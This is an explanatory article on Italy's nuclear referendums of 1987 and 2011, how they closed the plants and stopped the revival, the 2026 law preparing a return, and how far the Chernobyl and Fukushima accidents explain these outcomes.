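# Italy's nuclear referendums of 1987 and 2011, and whether an AI incident could bring a similar halt

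## What did Italians vote on in 1987, and how did the vote close the nuclear plants?

Italy has held two national votes on nuclear power, in November 1987 and June 2011, and large majorities went against it both times. The votes came soon after the reactor accidents at Chernobyl in April 1986 and Fukushima in March 2011. Italy closed its nuclear plants after the first vote, and the second ended a plan to build new ones. In September 2026 the Italian parliament passed a law preparing a return to nuclear power. This history is relevant to the current debate about whether a serious AI accident could make a country hold back a technology it was about to expand.

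The Chernobyl reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during an experiment that the staff were running without authorisation, according to the historian Labbate's *L'ultimo respiro del nucleare italiano* (2025). Graphite around the core caught fire, and the smoke carried radioactive strontium, caesium and iodine north, then west over central Europe, and finally into Italy. *Bisogno di storia* (Nebbia, 2011), a chronicle by a scientist who had opposed Italy's nuclear programme since the 1970s, describes contradictory reports of how much radioactivity had fallen and a confusing set of decrees on how much mozzarella or fresh vegetables people could safely eat.

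Italy had built four nuclear plants, each with one reactor, all owned by Enel, the state electricity company. The capacities and closing dates below come from the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy*, and the starting dates come from Certifico's *I referendum abrogativi del nucleare del 1987* (2022).

| Plant | Region | Net capacity (MW) | Commercial operation from | Permanent shutdown |
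|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latina | Lazio | 153 | 1964 | December 1987 |
| Garigliano | Campania | 150 | 1964 | March 1982 |
| Trino | Piedmont | 260 | 1965 | July 1990 |
| Caorso | Emilia-Romagna | 860 | 1981 | July 1990 |

Enel switched off the Garigliano plant in August 1978 and retired it in 1982, before both Chernobyl and the vote. The other three plants supplied less than 5% of Italy's electricity in 1986.

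Italy had repeatedly planned to build far more. In 1966 Enel aimed for 12,000 MW by 1980. The 1981 plan called for three new 2,000 MW plants, in Piedmont, Lombardy and Puglia, in addition to one of similar size at Montalto di Castro, on the coast north of Rome, where construction began in 1982. On 20 March 1986, five weeks before Chernobyl, a committee of ministers approved a new plan to finish Montalto, build a second plant at Trino ("Trino 2"), and find sites in Lombardy and Puglia by the end of the year. Caorso was the only plant Italy completed under two decades of such plans.

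Opponents turned to the abrogative referendum, which can only repeal all or part of an existing law. Under Article 75 of the constitution, 500,000 voters can demand one. The result has no effect unless more than half of all registered voters take part (the quorum). A Yes vote is a vote for repeal, so in 1987 it was a vote against nuclear power.

### The three questions

On 8 and 9 November 1987 Italians voted on five questions, two about the justice system and three about nuclear power. Each nuclear question targeted a narrow legal provision. *Sentenza 25/1987* (1987), the ruling by the Corte costituzionale (constitutional court) that let the vote go ahead, gives the exact wording of these provisions.

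The first question was about who chooses the sites for nuclear plants. Local authorities had been obstructing new plants since the 1970s. Under a siting law of 1975, the ministerial committee for economic planning, known as CIPE, picked the regions, and each region then had to name at least two possible sites. If a region missed the deadline, parliament had to pass an act to settle the matter. A paragraph added in January 1983 let CIPE choose the area itself instead, on the industry minister's proposal. A Yes vote would remove that paragraph.

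The second question concerned payments that the same 1983 law required Enel to make to municipalities and regions hosting power plants that ran on anything other than hydrocarbons, in practice coal and nuclear plants. Host municipalities and their neighbours received 0.50 lire per kilowatt-hour, plus 12,000 lire per kilowatt of nuclear capacity under construction or newly authorised. For the two 982 MW reactors at Montalto, the capacity payment alone came to about 23.6 billion lire. A Yes vote would end the payments for both coal and nuclear plants.

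The third question was about plants abroad. A 1973 law allowed Enel to set up or join companies with foreign partners to build and run nuclear plants. Enel had used it to take a one-third stake in the consortium that built Superphénix, a French fast breeder (a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it consumes). A Yes vote would delete the words that gave Enel this power.

None of the three referendums was about whether to close a plant or whether Italy should use nuclear power at all. This kind of referendum could only repeal laws, and the national energy plans were ministerial decisions. In 1981 the Corte costituzionale had also blocked a broader request, to repeal the articles of the 1975 law that governed nuclear siting, after examining it against the treaty that founded Euratom, the European atomic energy community. That left only fairly minor provisions to repeal. Boato and Sirtori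 (1987), two senators who had helped to collect the signatures, conceded in their bill *Norme per la sospensione della localizzazione, della costruzione e dell'esercizio di impianti* that a referendum could affect plants already running only indirectly, as implied political guidance.

The official results are in the Ministero dell'Interno's *Referendum popolari*:

| Question | Turnout | Yes votes | Yes (%) | No (%) |
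|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIPE's power to choose sites | 65.10% | 20,984,110 | 80.57 | 19.43 |
| Payments to host authorities | 65.12% | 20,618,624 | 79.71 | 20.29 |
| Enel's part in plants abroad | 65.09% | 18,795,852 | 71.86 | 28.14 |

The quorum was never in doubt, but voters were less enthusiastic than "80%" suggests. The Communist daily l'Unità (1987) noted that turnout was the lowest in forty years of the Republic. On each nuclear question, between 12% and 13.5% of voters cast a blank or invalid ballot, compared with about 3% in the referendum on wage indexation two years earlier. About 46% of registered voters voted Yes on siting. Turnout was nearly the same on the two justice questions, so it doesn't indicate how many people came out because of nuclear power. Still, no party could read a four-to-one margin as support for more reactors.

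### How the questions reached the ballot

Wilko Graf von Hardenberg, writing on the Environment & Society Portal in 2011, traces calls for a nuclear referendum to the late 1970s, when the small Radical Party was among those making them. On 8 May 1986, twelve days after the Chernobyl explosion, Edoardo Ronchi and other campaigners gave formal notice of the three referendum requests at the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court. On 6 August they delivered more than 950,000 signatures for each request, nearly double the number they needed. Environmental associations, the Greens, the Communist youth organisation and several small parties of the left took part in the campaign.

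The requests then had to pass two legal checks. An office of the Court of Cassation verified them and suggested merging them into one, which the Radicals and some of the other promoters opposed. In December 1986 the office let the three stand separately. The Constitutional Court then had to decide whether the constitution allowed the vote. Euratom was again the obvious obstacle, since Italians cannot use a referendum to repeal a law that ratifies a treaty. The judges found no conflict. They held that payments to municipalities were a domestic matter, that the European Community itself had recognised in 1978 that member states could choose sites, and that the 1973 law on foreign ventures gave Enel a commercial freedom the treaty did not require. The government did not file a brief against the requests. The court admitted all three on 16 January 1987.

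Parliament had meanwhile tried to delay a decision when, in June 1986, both chambers told the government to take no new nuclear initiatives until a national conference had weighed the benefits and risks. Environmentalists pulled out a few days before the conference, which met in Rome from 24 to 27 February 1987. The experts who attended argued against abandoning nuclear power, and the conference in effect reconfirmed the plan of March 1986. Labbate finds that politicians almost completely ignored the conference, partly because the government was about to fall.

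The government's fall nearly stopped the referendum from going ahead. Bettino Craxi, the Socialist prime minister, had agreed to hand over to a Christian Democrat in the spring of 1987. The handover went badly, the next government lost a confidence vote within days, and Italy held an early election on 14 June. Under the referendum law of 1970, an early election suspends any pending referendum, and the procedure cannot restart until 365 days after the election. Because the law also confined referendums to a window between 15 April and 15 June, the delay could reach two years. The same rules had delayed a divorce referendum from the spring of 1972 to May 1974.

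Boato and Sirtori alleged that the parties had forced the election to avoid the nuclear vote. The two senators were hardly neutral, and the quarrel between Socialists and Christian Democrats over the premiership is enough to explain the crisis. But the rules did allow parties to delay a referendum by forcing an election, and the senators proposed changing them so that the suspended referendums could take place that autumn, between 15 September and 15 December. Parliament made an exception, and the vote took place within those dates. The senators' bill would also have suspended the operation of the existing plants until the government had a new energy plan, which would have been unnecessary if a Yes vote could have stopped them.

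By November nearly every party was on the Yes side. The Socialists' record was more mixed than the common description of them as converts suggests. They had abstained on the nuclear part of the energy plan in 1977, and leading members had proposed a three-year moratorium (a suspension that can be lifted later) in 1979. Yet Craxi's government promised in 1985 to speed up energy projects, and approved the March 1986 plan. After Chernobyl the party backed all three questions, but insisted in a document quoted by Labbate that the vote was about the safety of nuclear power and not a Yes or No to the technology. Craxi wanted a pause of a few years, with research continuing.

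The Communists, in opposition, had supported civil nuclear power for decades, but they were already splitting over it before the accident. At their party congress, which ended on 13 April 1986, an anti-nuclear motion won just under half the votes. They too joined the Yes campaign. The Christian Democrats, the largest party in the government, feared losing votes and let their supporters vote according to conscience. Only the small Republican and Liberal parties defended the programme. Adolfo Battaglia, a Republican, was the minister of industry and had to deal with the result.

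### From the result to the closures

Legally, the vote took away CIPE's power to pick a site, ended the payments, and removed Enel's authority to enter nuclear ventures abroad. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that Italy's president had 120 days to abolish the provisions. The historian Matteo Gerlini concludes in a chapter of Kirchhof (2020), *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*, that these changes made sites for new plants very hard to find, perhaps almost impossible, but left existing plants and those already approved untouched.

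Even the third change had less immediate effect than Labbate's account suggests. Labbate writes that Enel had to give up all its nuclear holdings abroad, but the World Nuclear Association records that Enel did not sell its share in the Superphénix consortium until 1998. The later sale fits better with Gerlini's reading that the vote barred new investments.

Everything else was a political choice, and at first the government chose to keep some nuclear power. On 10 November, the day after polling closed, two Green deputies demanded the immediate suspension of all nuclear activity. Battaglia, who had publicly played down the result, was instead preparing a committee to draft a new energy plan, and most of its members appeared to favour nuclear power. Two days later, according to a headline in the *Corriere della sera*, Enel was asking who would repay it 6,550 billion lire if Italy left nuclear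 power. By the time Battaglia's committee first met, on 30 November, the governing parties had agreed to build no further plants for the time being but to keep a "limited" nuclear presence in research and electricity production.

The first closures came in the same weeks, when the government of Giovanni Goria, a Christian Democrat, closed Latina for good and halted work on Trino 2. It also ordered safety checks at Caorso and at the existing Trino plant, and a study of whether Montalto could run on gas. Latina was the easiest plant to give up. It was small and more than twenty years old, and Gerlini dates the closing of its reactor to November 1986, a year before the referendum. Trino 2 was at an early stage, so stopping it meant abandoning plans more than completed construction.

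On 18 December 1987, less than six weeks after the vote, the Chamber of Deputies endorsed the limited nuclear presence. The government had made it a question of confidence, so a defeat would have brought it down. Greens and other opponents protested that the people had already decided. Battaglia replied that the meaning of the vote was open to interpretation, which was legally correct but politically harder to defend. The campaigners had presented the vote as a judgment on energy policy, and Giovanni Berlinguer, the Communists' environment spokesman, said voters evidently wished to move beyond nuclear power. But the Socialists had asked for Yes votes by arguing that a Yes did not mean abandoning nuclear power. The mandate to stop expanding nuclear power was clear enough, but a mandate to shut working plants had to be inferred.

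The compromise failed over the Montalto di Castro plant. The government had promised a decision by 31 January 1988 but let the date pass to avoid a fight with the Socialists. On 10 March it ordered construction to resume, which was legal because the plant already had approval. The Socialists revolted, and Goria resigned the next day.

Ciriaco De Mita, another Christian Democrat, formed a government in April with the same five parties and the same minister of industry, but it told Battaglia's committee to drop nuclear power as a source of supply. The experts complied with some reluctance. Their report, finished on 30 June, still described nuclear power with safer technology as "indispensable" for Italy to meet the European Community's energy targets. The new national energy plan, which De Mita presented to parliament in September 1988, nonetheless ended nuclear generation and kept only research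 into "intrinsically safe" reactors. With this plan, Italy decided to leave nuclear power, ten months after the referendum and under a different prime minister.

The government carried out the rest of that decision in 1989 and 1990. In 1989, work began to convert Montalto, which the World Nuclear Association describes as almost complete, into a conventional power station. Cirene, a 40 MW experimental reactor of Italian design on the Latina site, passed its hydraulic tests that year but was never loaded with fuel. No referendum question had concerned either plant. Caorso and Trino stood idle while their formal status remained undecided. In July 1990, two years and eight months after the vote, CIPE, the government committee that voters had stripped of its power to impose a site, ordered both to close permanently.

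## How did the 2011 vote stop the revival, and how long did the stop last?

After the last closures in 1990, no Italian law prevented a government from building reactors again. *Il referendum sull'energia nucleare*, a briefing for the Senate (Buonomo and Bonanni, 2011), notes that the 1962 law on the peaceful use of nuclear energy was still in force. Parliament also partly reversed the 1987 vote. A 1991 law let Enel set up companies again, including foreign ones, and a 2004 law expressly allowed Italian producers to build and run power plants abroad.

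Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right coalition won the election of April 2008, and a month later the new government said it would start building nuclear plants within five years. Claudio Scajola, the minister in charge, called the 1987 phase-out a "€50 billion mistake", according to World Nuclear News' *Italy says no*. A law of July 2009 made nuclear power a central part of energy policy, with the aim of generating 25% of Italy's electricity from it by 2030. The law also required rules on sites and licences, which the government issued in February 2010. The government's draft offered host areas €3,000 per megawatt a year during construction, or about €5 million a year for one large reactor, although voters had abolished payments of this kind in 1987.

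In August 2009 Enel set up a 50:50 company with EDF, the French state-controlled utility, to study building at least four EPRs, large French-designed reactors of 1,650 MW each. Four would have had more than four times the combined capacity of Italy's old plants. According to the World Nuclear Association, Enel expected a licence for the first site in 2011, construction from 2015 and electricity from 2020. So when the vote came there was still no site and no building work, and much less to abandon than in 1987.

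Three southern regions, Puglia, Campania and Basilicata, passed laws banning nuclear plants from their territory. The Constitutional Court struck these laws down in November 2010.

### The government tries to avoid the vote

Italia dei Valori, an opposition party led by the former prosecutor Antonio Di Pietro, had meanwhile asked for a referendum to repeal some 70 of the new provisions. The Constitutional Court admitted the question on 12 January 2011. The judges found that the Euratom treaty was no obstacle because it imposed duties on research and safety but neither required countries to build nuclear plants nor prevented them from banning such plants. For the first time, Italians could vote on whether to have nuclear plants, not just on siting powers and payments. The court ruled two months before the Fukushima accident, so the accident did not prompt the referendum.

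On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast, and the fuel in three reactors melted. Hydrogen explosions and radioactive releases followed, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl.

Berlusconi's government reacted within two weeks with a moratorium of at least one year on building nuclear plants. In April it proposed repealing most of its own nuclear rules, and parliament did so in late May. Under Italian law, a referendum lapses if parliament repeals the disputed provisions first, and Berlusconi was open about wanting to avoid the vote. On 26 April, at a press conference with the French president Nicolas Sarkozy, he said that a referendum held then would have made nuclear power impossible in Italy for many years. The new law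 also left open a return to nuclear power. One paragraph only suspended the nuclear programme while the government gathered more evidence on safety, and another provided for a new national energy strategy.

The manoeuvre failed because the Constitutional Court had ruled in 1978 that parliament can't cancel a referendum by replacing the old law with a new one that has the same guiding principles and essential content. On 1 June the Court of Cassation ruled that the vote should go ahead and applied the question to the two remaining paragraphs. The Constitutional Court cleared the rewritten question on 7 June, five days before the polls opened. Parliament had already repealed most of the nuclear rules by then, and voters removed the part that would have let the government revive them.

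The government's only remaining defence was low turnout. Berlusconi urged people not to vote, and several ministers did the same. Representatives of major universities and scientific institutions asked voters not to cast the nuclear ballot. An advisory regional vote in Sardinia in mid-May had already suggested that this might not work. Turnout was nearly 60%, and about 97% of voters opposed nuclear plants and waste storage on the island.

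The nuclear question also shared the ballot with three others. Two were about water, one on the privatisation of local services and the other on water charges. The third proposed ending a rule that let the prime minister and other ministers avoid attending their criminal trials while in office. Each question had its own ballot paper and turnout count, but the other three gave people reasons to go to the polls that had nothing to do with reactors.

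### The result and the quorum

Italians voted on 12 and 13 June 2011. *La forza giuridica del referendum* (Cabiddu, 2026), a law professor's case against the recent nuclear law, reports 25,643,652 Yes votes (94.05%) and 1,622,090 No votes (5.95%). It puts turnout at 57.01%, while World Nuclear News puts it at 54.79%. Both are right, because the higher figure covers only voters living in Italy, while the lower one includes the roughly three million registered voters abroad, who took part at a much lower rate. The quorum depends on the lower figure, which counts every registered voter.

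The quorum explains why Berlusconi asked people to stay at home rather than vote No. Suppose that 40 of every 100 registered voters want to repeal a law and 15 want to keep it. If all 55 vote, the referendum is valid and repeal wins easily. If six of the 15 stay at home, turnout falls to 49, which is below the quorum, and the law survives. A No vote is useful only if the No side can win outright. Otherwise it helps the other side reach the quorum, while an abstention adds to those of people who never vote. The tactic also had a good record, as no repeal referendum had reached the quorum since 1995.

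Opponents of the repeal could not have invalidated the 2011 vote by staying at home to keep turnout below half. About 50.4 million people had the right to vote, and the Yes votes alone came to nearly 51% of the electorate, roughly 400,000 more than half. The same tactic would have succeeded in 1987, when Yes voters were less than half of the electorate.

Berlusconi conceded before the polls had closed, saying Italy would have to "say goodbye to nuclear power" and concentrate on renewables. The Enel-EDF plan had lost its legal basis. Umberto Veronesi, the head of the new Nuclear Safety Agency, accepted the result but said it was a grave error to face future energy shortages without nuclear power.

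### How far a repeal binds parliament

The constitution doesn't specify how long parliament must respect a repeal. The Corte costituzionale's main ruling on this concerned the first water question on the same ballot, which had repealed rules restricting local authorities' freedom to run public services through their own companies. The government brought in similar rules, excluding water, 23 days after the repeal became official. Six regions challenged them, and the court struck them down in judgment 199 of July 2012. Ferri, in *Abrogazione popolare e vincolo per il legislatore*, notes that this was the first time the court had annulled a law for restoring what voters had repealed.

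The judges also said that Parliament can legislate on the subject again, but can't bring back the repealed rules, in form or in substance, unless the "political framework" or the "factual circumstances" have changed. They did not say how much change is enough or how many years must pass. Ferri argues that this restriction cannot last forever, if only because voters may change their minds.

Cabiddu argues that the ban still applies to nuclear power. She reads the judgment as requiring a change in both the political framework and the facts before the ban ends. In her view, a new government or parliament isn't enough to change the political framework, because what matters is the attitude to nuclear power. She also argues that the facts haven't changed, because the small reactors now on offer still split atoms and produce radioactive waste.

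This is a serious argument, but the judgment's wording doesn't support it. The court said the ban is justified where there has been no change in either respect. That suggests a change in one would be enough, which is how Ferri reads it. The technology is also only one of the relevant facts. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Europe's climate targets have changed the case for nuclear reactors of any size. The gap is now fifteen years, not 23 days, and there have been three general elections in between. The court has not ruled on the point and could still decide against the government, but the 2011 vote looks more like a political obstacle than a legal one.

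### The law of 2026

The return began in May 2023, when parliament approved a motion urging the government to consider nuclear power. That September the government set up the National Platform for Sustainable Nuclear Power to work out a timetable. The cabinet of Giorgia Meloni, the right-wing prime minister, approved a bill in October 2025. The Chamber of Deputies passed it on 4 June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate gave final approval on 23 September by 81 to 51.

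The new nuclear law is an enabling law (*legge delega*), in which parliament sets the principles and tells the government to write the detailed rules by decree. *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026), from the fact-checking site Pagella Politica, stresses that the law does not authorise any plant or choose any site. The decrees must cover licensing, safety, fuel, waste and the criteria for sites. The law also provides for an independent safety authority, consultation with local communities, and compensation for areas that host plants.

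Reports differ on which reactors the law permits. Il Post's *Il parlamento ha approvato una legge delega sul nucleare* (2026) reports that the law excludes large conventional plants and allows only small modular reactors, which are meant to be largely factory-built and usually have less than 300 MW of capacity. According to Pagella Politica, the law contains no list of approved plants, and the government emphasised small reactors in the debate. The passages Cabiddu quotes refer only to "sustainable" nuclear energy, with no limit on size, so the decrees may have to specify which reactors are allowed.

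The government has until October 2027 to issue them. According to Radiocor's *Nucleare*, the energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, promised on 10 November to present drafts by the end of 2026. He has mentioned 2033 or 2034 for the first plants. EDF, its reactor subsidiary Nuward and several Italian companies announced on the day of the Senate vote that they hoped to have a small reactor in Italy by 2035. These dates are ambitions, and no company has a licence or a site.

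Supporters say the law is compatible with the two referendums because both the technology and the world have changed. "Nuclear power is not a return to the past," Pichetto Fratin said after the vote, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026). He told the Senate that volatile energy markets, geopolitical tension and climate goals had given the debate "a new dimension". This argument is useful both politically and as legal preparation, since it closely matches the test in judgment 199.

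Critics mainly reply that voters rejected nuclear fission, whatever the reactor's size. L'Indipendente's *Nucleare approvato il ddl sui piccoli reattori sostenibili che ancora non esistono* (2026) adds that new fuels and cooling systems could create kinds of waste that nobody has yet handled on an industrial scale. Others doubt that anyone will pay for the reactors. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites industry estimates of €3 billion to €6 billion for a 300 MW reactor, or €10,000 to €20,000 per kilowatt, excluding grid costs. Michele Governatori of the climate think tank ECCO welcomes the legal framework but expects it to reveal how little interest private investors have.

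Public opinion has moved towards nuclear power, though how far depends on the question. In June 2021 one poll found that a third of Italians favoured reconsidering it. A month later, in a poll for a pro-nuclear group, more than half would not rule out "advanced" nuclear technologies in the future. A 2023 survey found that 39% favoured nuclear energy and 36% opposed it. In late 2024 the pollster SWG found that 48% supported building plants in Italy and 24% opposed it, and in June 2026 the firm Only Numbers put support for next-generation plants at about 55%. Support is strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl. None of these polls asked about a reactor in the respondent's own area, and Italy still cannot find a municipality willing to take its nuclear waste.

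A third referendum is possible but unlikely before 2029. Alfonso Pecoraro Scanio, a former environment minister, promised in May 2025 to start collecting the required 500,000 signatures as soon as the law passed, according to Italpress' *Pecoraro Scanio "Pronti al referendum su vecchio nucleare"*. Italpress reported a renewed call from him in June 2026. By early December there was no sign that anyone had filed a request, probably because of the calendar. The 1970 referendum law bars new requests in the last year of a parliament and for six months after an election is called, and the present parliament's term ends in autumn 2027. Pichetto Fratin says he does not fear a referendum, according to Sky TG24's *Pichetto Fratin* (2026). He has some reason for confidence, since the quorum now favours the government. Turnout was only about 30% for the five repeal questions of June 2025, on labour law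 and citizenship.

The general election due in 2027 is a nearer threat to the plan. Apart from two small centrist parties, the whole opposition voted against the bill in the Chamber. According to La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *A 40 anni da Chernobyl il nuovo sì al nucleare italiano*, a centre-left government would very probably stop the programme. It could do so by not issuing the decrees or by repealing them.

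The 2011 vote kept nuclear power off the government's agenda for about twelve years, and parliament did not legislate for a return until fifteen years after it. The first stop lasted about two decades, from 1987 to 2008. Italy has generated no nuclear power since the late 1980s, and even on the minister's timetable the gap in generation will exceed forty years.

### What the stop has cost

Italy depends on imported electricity and gas. According to the World Nuclear Association, it imported a record 55.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, about a fifth of its consumption, mostly from Switzerland and France. Net of exports, it imported 51 TWh. Gas supplied 44% of the electricity generated in Italy. About 5% of the electricity Italians use is nuclear, all of it imported, which is roughly the share that Italy's own nuclear plants provided in 1986.

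Four EPRs running 90% of the time would produce about 52 TWh a year, almost exactly Italy's net imports. That is the scale of what the 2011 vote cancelled, but not necessarily how much electricity Italy lost, because Enel and EDF might not have finished the reactors on time.

Decommissioning is another expense. Customers paid for it through their electricity bills until 2023, when the state budget took over. Cabiddu reports a ceiling of €400 million a year, which cuts reduced to about €250 million for 2024. The work was originally due to finish by 2020, but crews began dismantling the inside of Caorso's reactor building only in late 2024. Italy still has no national repository for the waste. Building one would cost an estimated €1.5 billion, and the European Commission has opened proceedings over the country's waste programme. Italy would have faced most of these costs anyway, because it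 had to dismantle the plants eventually. The 2011 vote did not affect the bill, since the plants had been shut for two decades. The first stop did close plants early, above all Caorso, which lost most of its working life.

The bigger claims are much harder to check. Scajola was a minister promoting new reactors when he gave the €50 billion figure, and World Nuclear News reports no calculation behind it. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, blames the phase-out for "major costs for the whole economy" and links Italy's high electricity prices to imports, oil and gas. In the second half of 2023, Italian households paid an average of 25.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, over four cents more than the French. Taxes, networks and gas prices also affect bills, so it is unclear how much of that gap is due to the referendums. Enel, the developer, forecast that its new reactors would supply electricity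 about 30% more cheaply, but nobody had started building them.

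## Was it the accidents that stopped nuclear power in Italy?

The usual account is that Chernobyl frightened Italians into voting nuclear power out. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, calls Italy "the most direct case" of the accident's effect on nuclear power. No law banned new plants when Berlusconi's government planned its reactors, so Carnegie is wrong to say that the 1987 vote led to a ban.

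There are three other explanations. Parties and protest movements may have been ready to use an accident when one came. The building programme may have been failing anyway. And in 2011, many people may have voted to oppose Berlusconi rather than nuclear power.

The accidents seem to have been only part of the cause. Chernobyl led Italy to close its working plants early and abandon the one large project under way, but most of the reactors it had planned were already lost by 1986. Fukushima probably helped the 2011 vote reach the quorum, though Enel might never have built the reactors that the vote stopped.

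### What the polls show

The best comparison of Italian opinion before and after the first accident comes from Eurobarometer, the European Community's regular opinion survey. People could answer that nuclear power was worthwhile, that its risks were unacceptable, or that it was of no interest. In 1978 the Italians who found it worthwhile outnumbered those who found the risks unacceptable by 24 percentage points. In 1987 the second group led by 46 points. The sociologists Koopmans and Duyvendak compared these figures with those for seven other countries in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995), and Italy's 70-point swing was the largest.

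Chernobyl happened between the two surveys, but that period also covers eight other years, including 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The surveys therefore can't show how much of the swing came after April 1986.

Gerlini's chapter in Kirchhof lists three polls from before Fukushima. In 2007, 83% of Italians opposed nuclear power, and in 2008, 54% favoured it, each in a sample of 800. Gerlini does not give the questions, but different wording probably accounts for much of the reversal, since no major accident or other obvious shock explains it. In 2010, a Eurobarometer survey found that 62% wanted to reduce nuclear power's share of energy. Italy already had no nuclear generation, so this is best read as general dislike, but it shows that a majority was hostile a year before Fukushima.

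The 94% Yes vote in 2011 overstates the opposition, because the government's side had reason to abstain. Nearly 51% of all registered voters voted Yes, which is a safer minimum estimate.

### Were the accidents relevant to Italy's reactors?

Chernobyl had a very different design from the plants Italy closed. Csereklyei (2013) explains in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* that most reactors use water both to remove heat and to slow neutrons enough to sustain the chain reaction. If the water boils away, the reaction dies down. At Chernobyl, graphite slowed the neutrons and the cooling water absorbed some of them, so the reaction sped up as the water turned to steam. The operators had also withdrawn nearly all the control rods, and the reactor had no proper containment structure.

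Trino, Caorso and the two reactors under construction at Montalto were ordinary water reactors, so they could not have run out of control the way Chernobyl did. Latina did contain graphite, but its coolant was gas, which cannot boil. The reactor at Three Mile Island was more like Italy's. It was a pressurised water reactor, like Trino, and about half its core melted after a valve stuck open and the operators failed to notice, but very little radiation reached the public.

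Fukushima resembled Italy's old plants more than its planned ones. It had early General Electric boiling water reactors, and Garigliano and Caorso had also used boiling water reactors from General Electric. The EPRs planned for Italy were newer pressurised water reactors with a "core catcher", a structure to hold melted fuel. However, the Fukushima reactors had shut down as intended before the tsunami cut off their cooling, and EPRs also need cooling after a shutdown, so it was reasonable to ask what the accident meant for them. People could also reasonably doubt operators and regulators, whatever the design. But technical similarity doesn't explain why Italy reacted more strongly than countries with the same kinds of reactor.

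### Why other countries reacted differently

If fallout alone drove the reaction to Chernobyl, protest should have been greatest in the countries that received the most. Koopmans and Duyvendak tested this by counting the anti-nuclear protests reported from 1975 to 1989 in one national newspaper per country, covering West Germany, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands but not Italy. After the accident, protests surged only in West Germany, where people held mass demonstrations, blockaded sites and sabotaged electricity pylons. Protests increased slightly in France and Switzerland, though of the two, only Switzerland had a substantial rise in participants, and nothing changed in the Netherlands.

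Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute these differences mainly to political opportunity, meaning the openings a political system gives a protest movement, such as divided elites, sympathetic parties or a right to call referendums. West Germans were already campaigning against a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where a demonstration had drawn 80,000 people less than a month before Chernobyl. The Social Democrats, then out of government, also opposed the plant.

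In France every major party supported nuclear power, and officials could claim almost unchallenged that the radioactive clouds from Chernobyl had stopped at the border. In Kehl, on the German side of the Rhine, children were not allowed to play on the grass and lettuces were left unharvested, while French authorities across the bridge declared similar lettuces harmless.

One weakness of this evidence is that it measures protest rather than policy. The Dutch government faced an election soon after Chernobyl and quickly postponed its decision on two new plants. That left the movement little to protest about, so a count of protests would miss the accident's effect on Dutch policy. The Swiss government also postponed its most disputed project, at Kaiseraugst. West Germany had by far the most protest, yet nuclear power still supplied 34% of its electricity in 1988.

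Exposure to fallout did matter within Sweden. Mehic compared municipalities with different amounts of radioactive caesium on the ground. Voters in the more contaminated ones were more likely to support the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988, even after allowing for their earlier views on nuclear power. Opposition to nuclear power also rose there, mainly among people who followed local media closely. These voters all had the same national parties and laws, so the comparison isolates the effect of fallout better than one between countries can.

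Koopmans and Duyvendak's wider comparison includes Italy. In the table below, a positive margin means more people found the risks unacceptable than found nuclear power worthwhile. The Swiss margins come from referendums in 1979 and 1990, because Eurobarometer did not cover Switzerland.

| Country | Average first-year fallout dose | Margin in 1978 | Margin in 1987 | Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 | Actual share in 1988 |
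|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | High | −24 | +46 | 43% | 0% |
| Denmark | Low | −3 | +49 | 23% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | Low | −32 | +1 | 43% | 19% |
| Switzerland | Medium | −2 | +10 | 44% | 37% |
| West Germany | Medium | +11 | +19 | 47% | 34% |
| Netherlands | Low | +26 | +27 | 43% | 5% |
| France | Low | +2 | −3 | 68% | 70% |
| Belgium | Not given | +12 | +6 | 50% | 66% |

The simple account fits Italy, which had a high dose and a large swing in opinion, but not Denmark, where opinion moved almost as far despite little fallout. Denmark's parliament had rejected nuclear power in 1985, a year before Chernobyl. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that opinion mostly followed whether opponents had managed to stop the plants. Where building went ahead, people came to accept nuclear power, and where it stalled, they took this as a sign that something was wrong with the technology.

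That order of events is only partly convincing for Italy. The 0% in the table reflects what happened after the referendum, and the government did not decide to leave nuclear power until 1988. The closures therefore cannot explain what people told interviewers in 1987, though the long failure to build new plants might.

Sweden's experience suggests that a right to vote on nuclear power was not enough to stop it. In a 1980 referendum, held after Three Mile Island, about 40% voted to phase out nuclear power immediately, but the winning proposal put the phase-out in the distant future. After Chernobyl, the Swedish government did not speed this up despite great public pressure, and about two thirds of the plants were still running in 2010.

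### A programme already in trouble

In 1964 Italy was the world's third-largest producer of nuclear electricity, after the United States and Britain. Its first three plants generated 4.2% of the country's power in 1965, and nuclear power's share was still below 5% in 1986.

Gerlini traces the stagnation to causes that had little to do with accidents. In 1963 a press and political campaign brought down Felice Ippolito, the head of the national nuclear agency and the main advocate of a large programme. A court sentenced him to eleven years in prison for irregularities in running the agency, though an appeal court later threw out most of the case. The affair greatly weakened the agency.

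The government created Enel when it nationalised the electricity industry in 1962. Enel had to compensate the former owners and received no capital fund of its own until 1973. That fund was too small for a nuclear programme, and inflation reached double figures the next year.

The 1973 oil crisis led the government to try again. In December 1975 it proposed as many as 20 nuclear stations by 1985. Enel had already ordered four but could not find sites for them. Local activists fought the programme even when their parties supported it in Rome, and no government was willing to use its legal powers to override local opposition. By the end of the 1970s only the Montalto station had a realistic chance of completion.

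Opposition was also growing before Chernobyl. The Three Mile Island accident worried people living near existing or proposed sites. But Gerlini thinks the turning point was the dispute over American cruise missiles at Comiso in Sicily, when the Communist Party endorsed the demands of a peace movement that overlapped with the anti-nuclear one. Opponents of proposed plants won local referendums in two Lombardy towns, Viadana in 1984 and San Benedetto Po in 1985.

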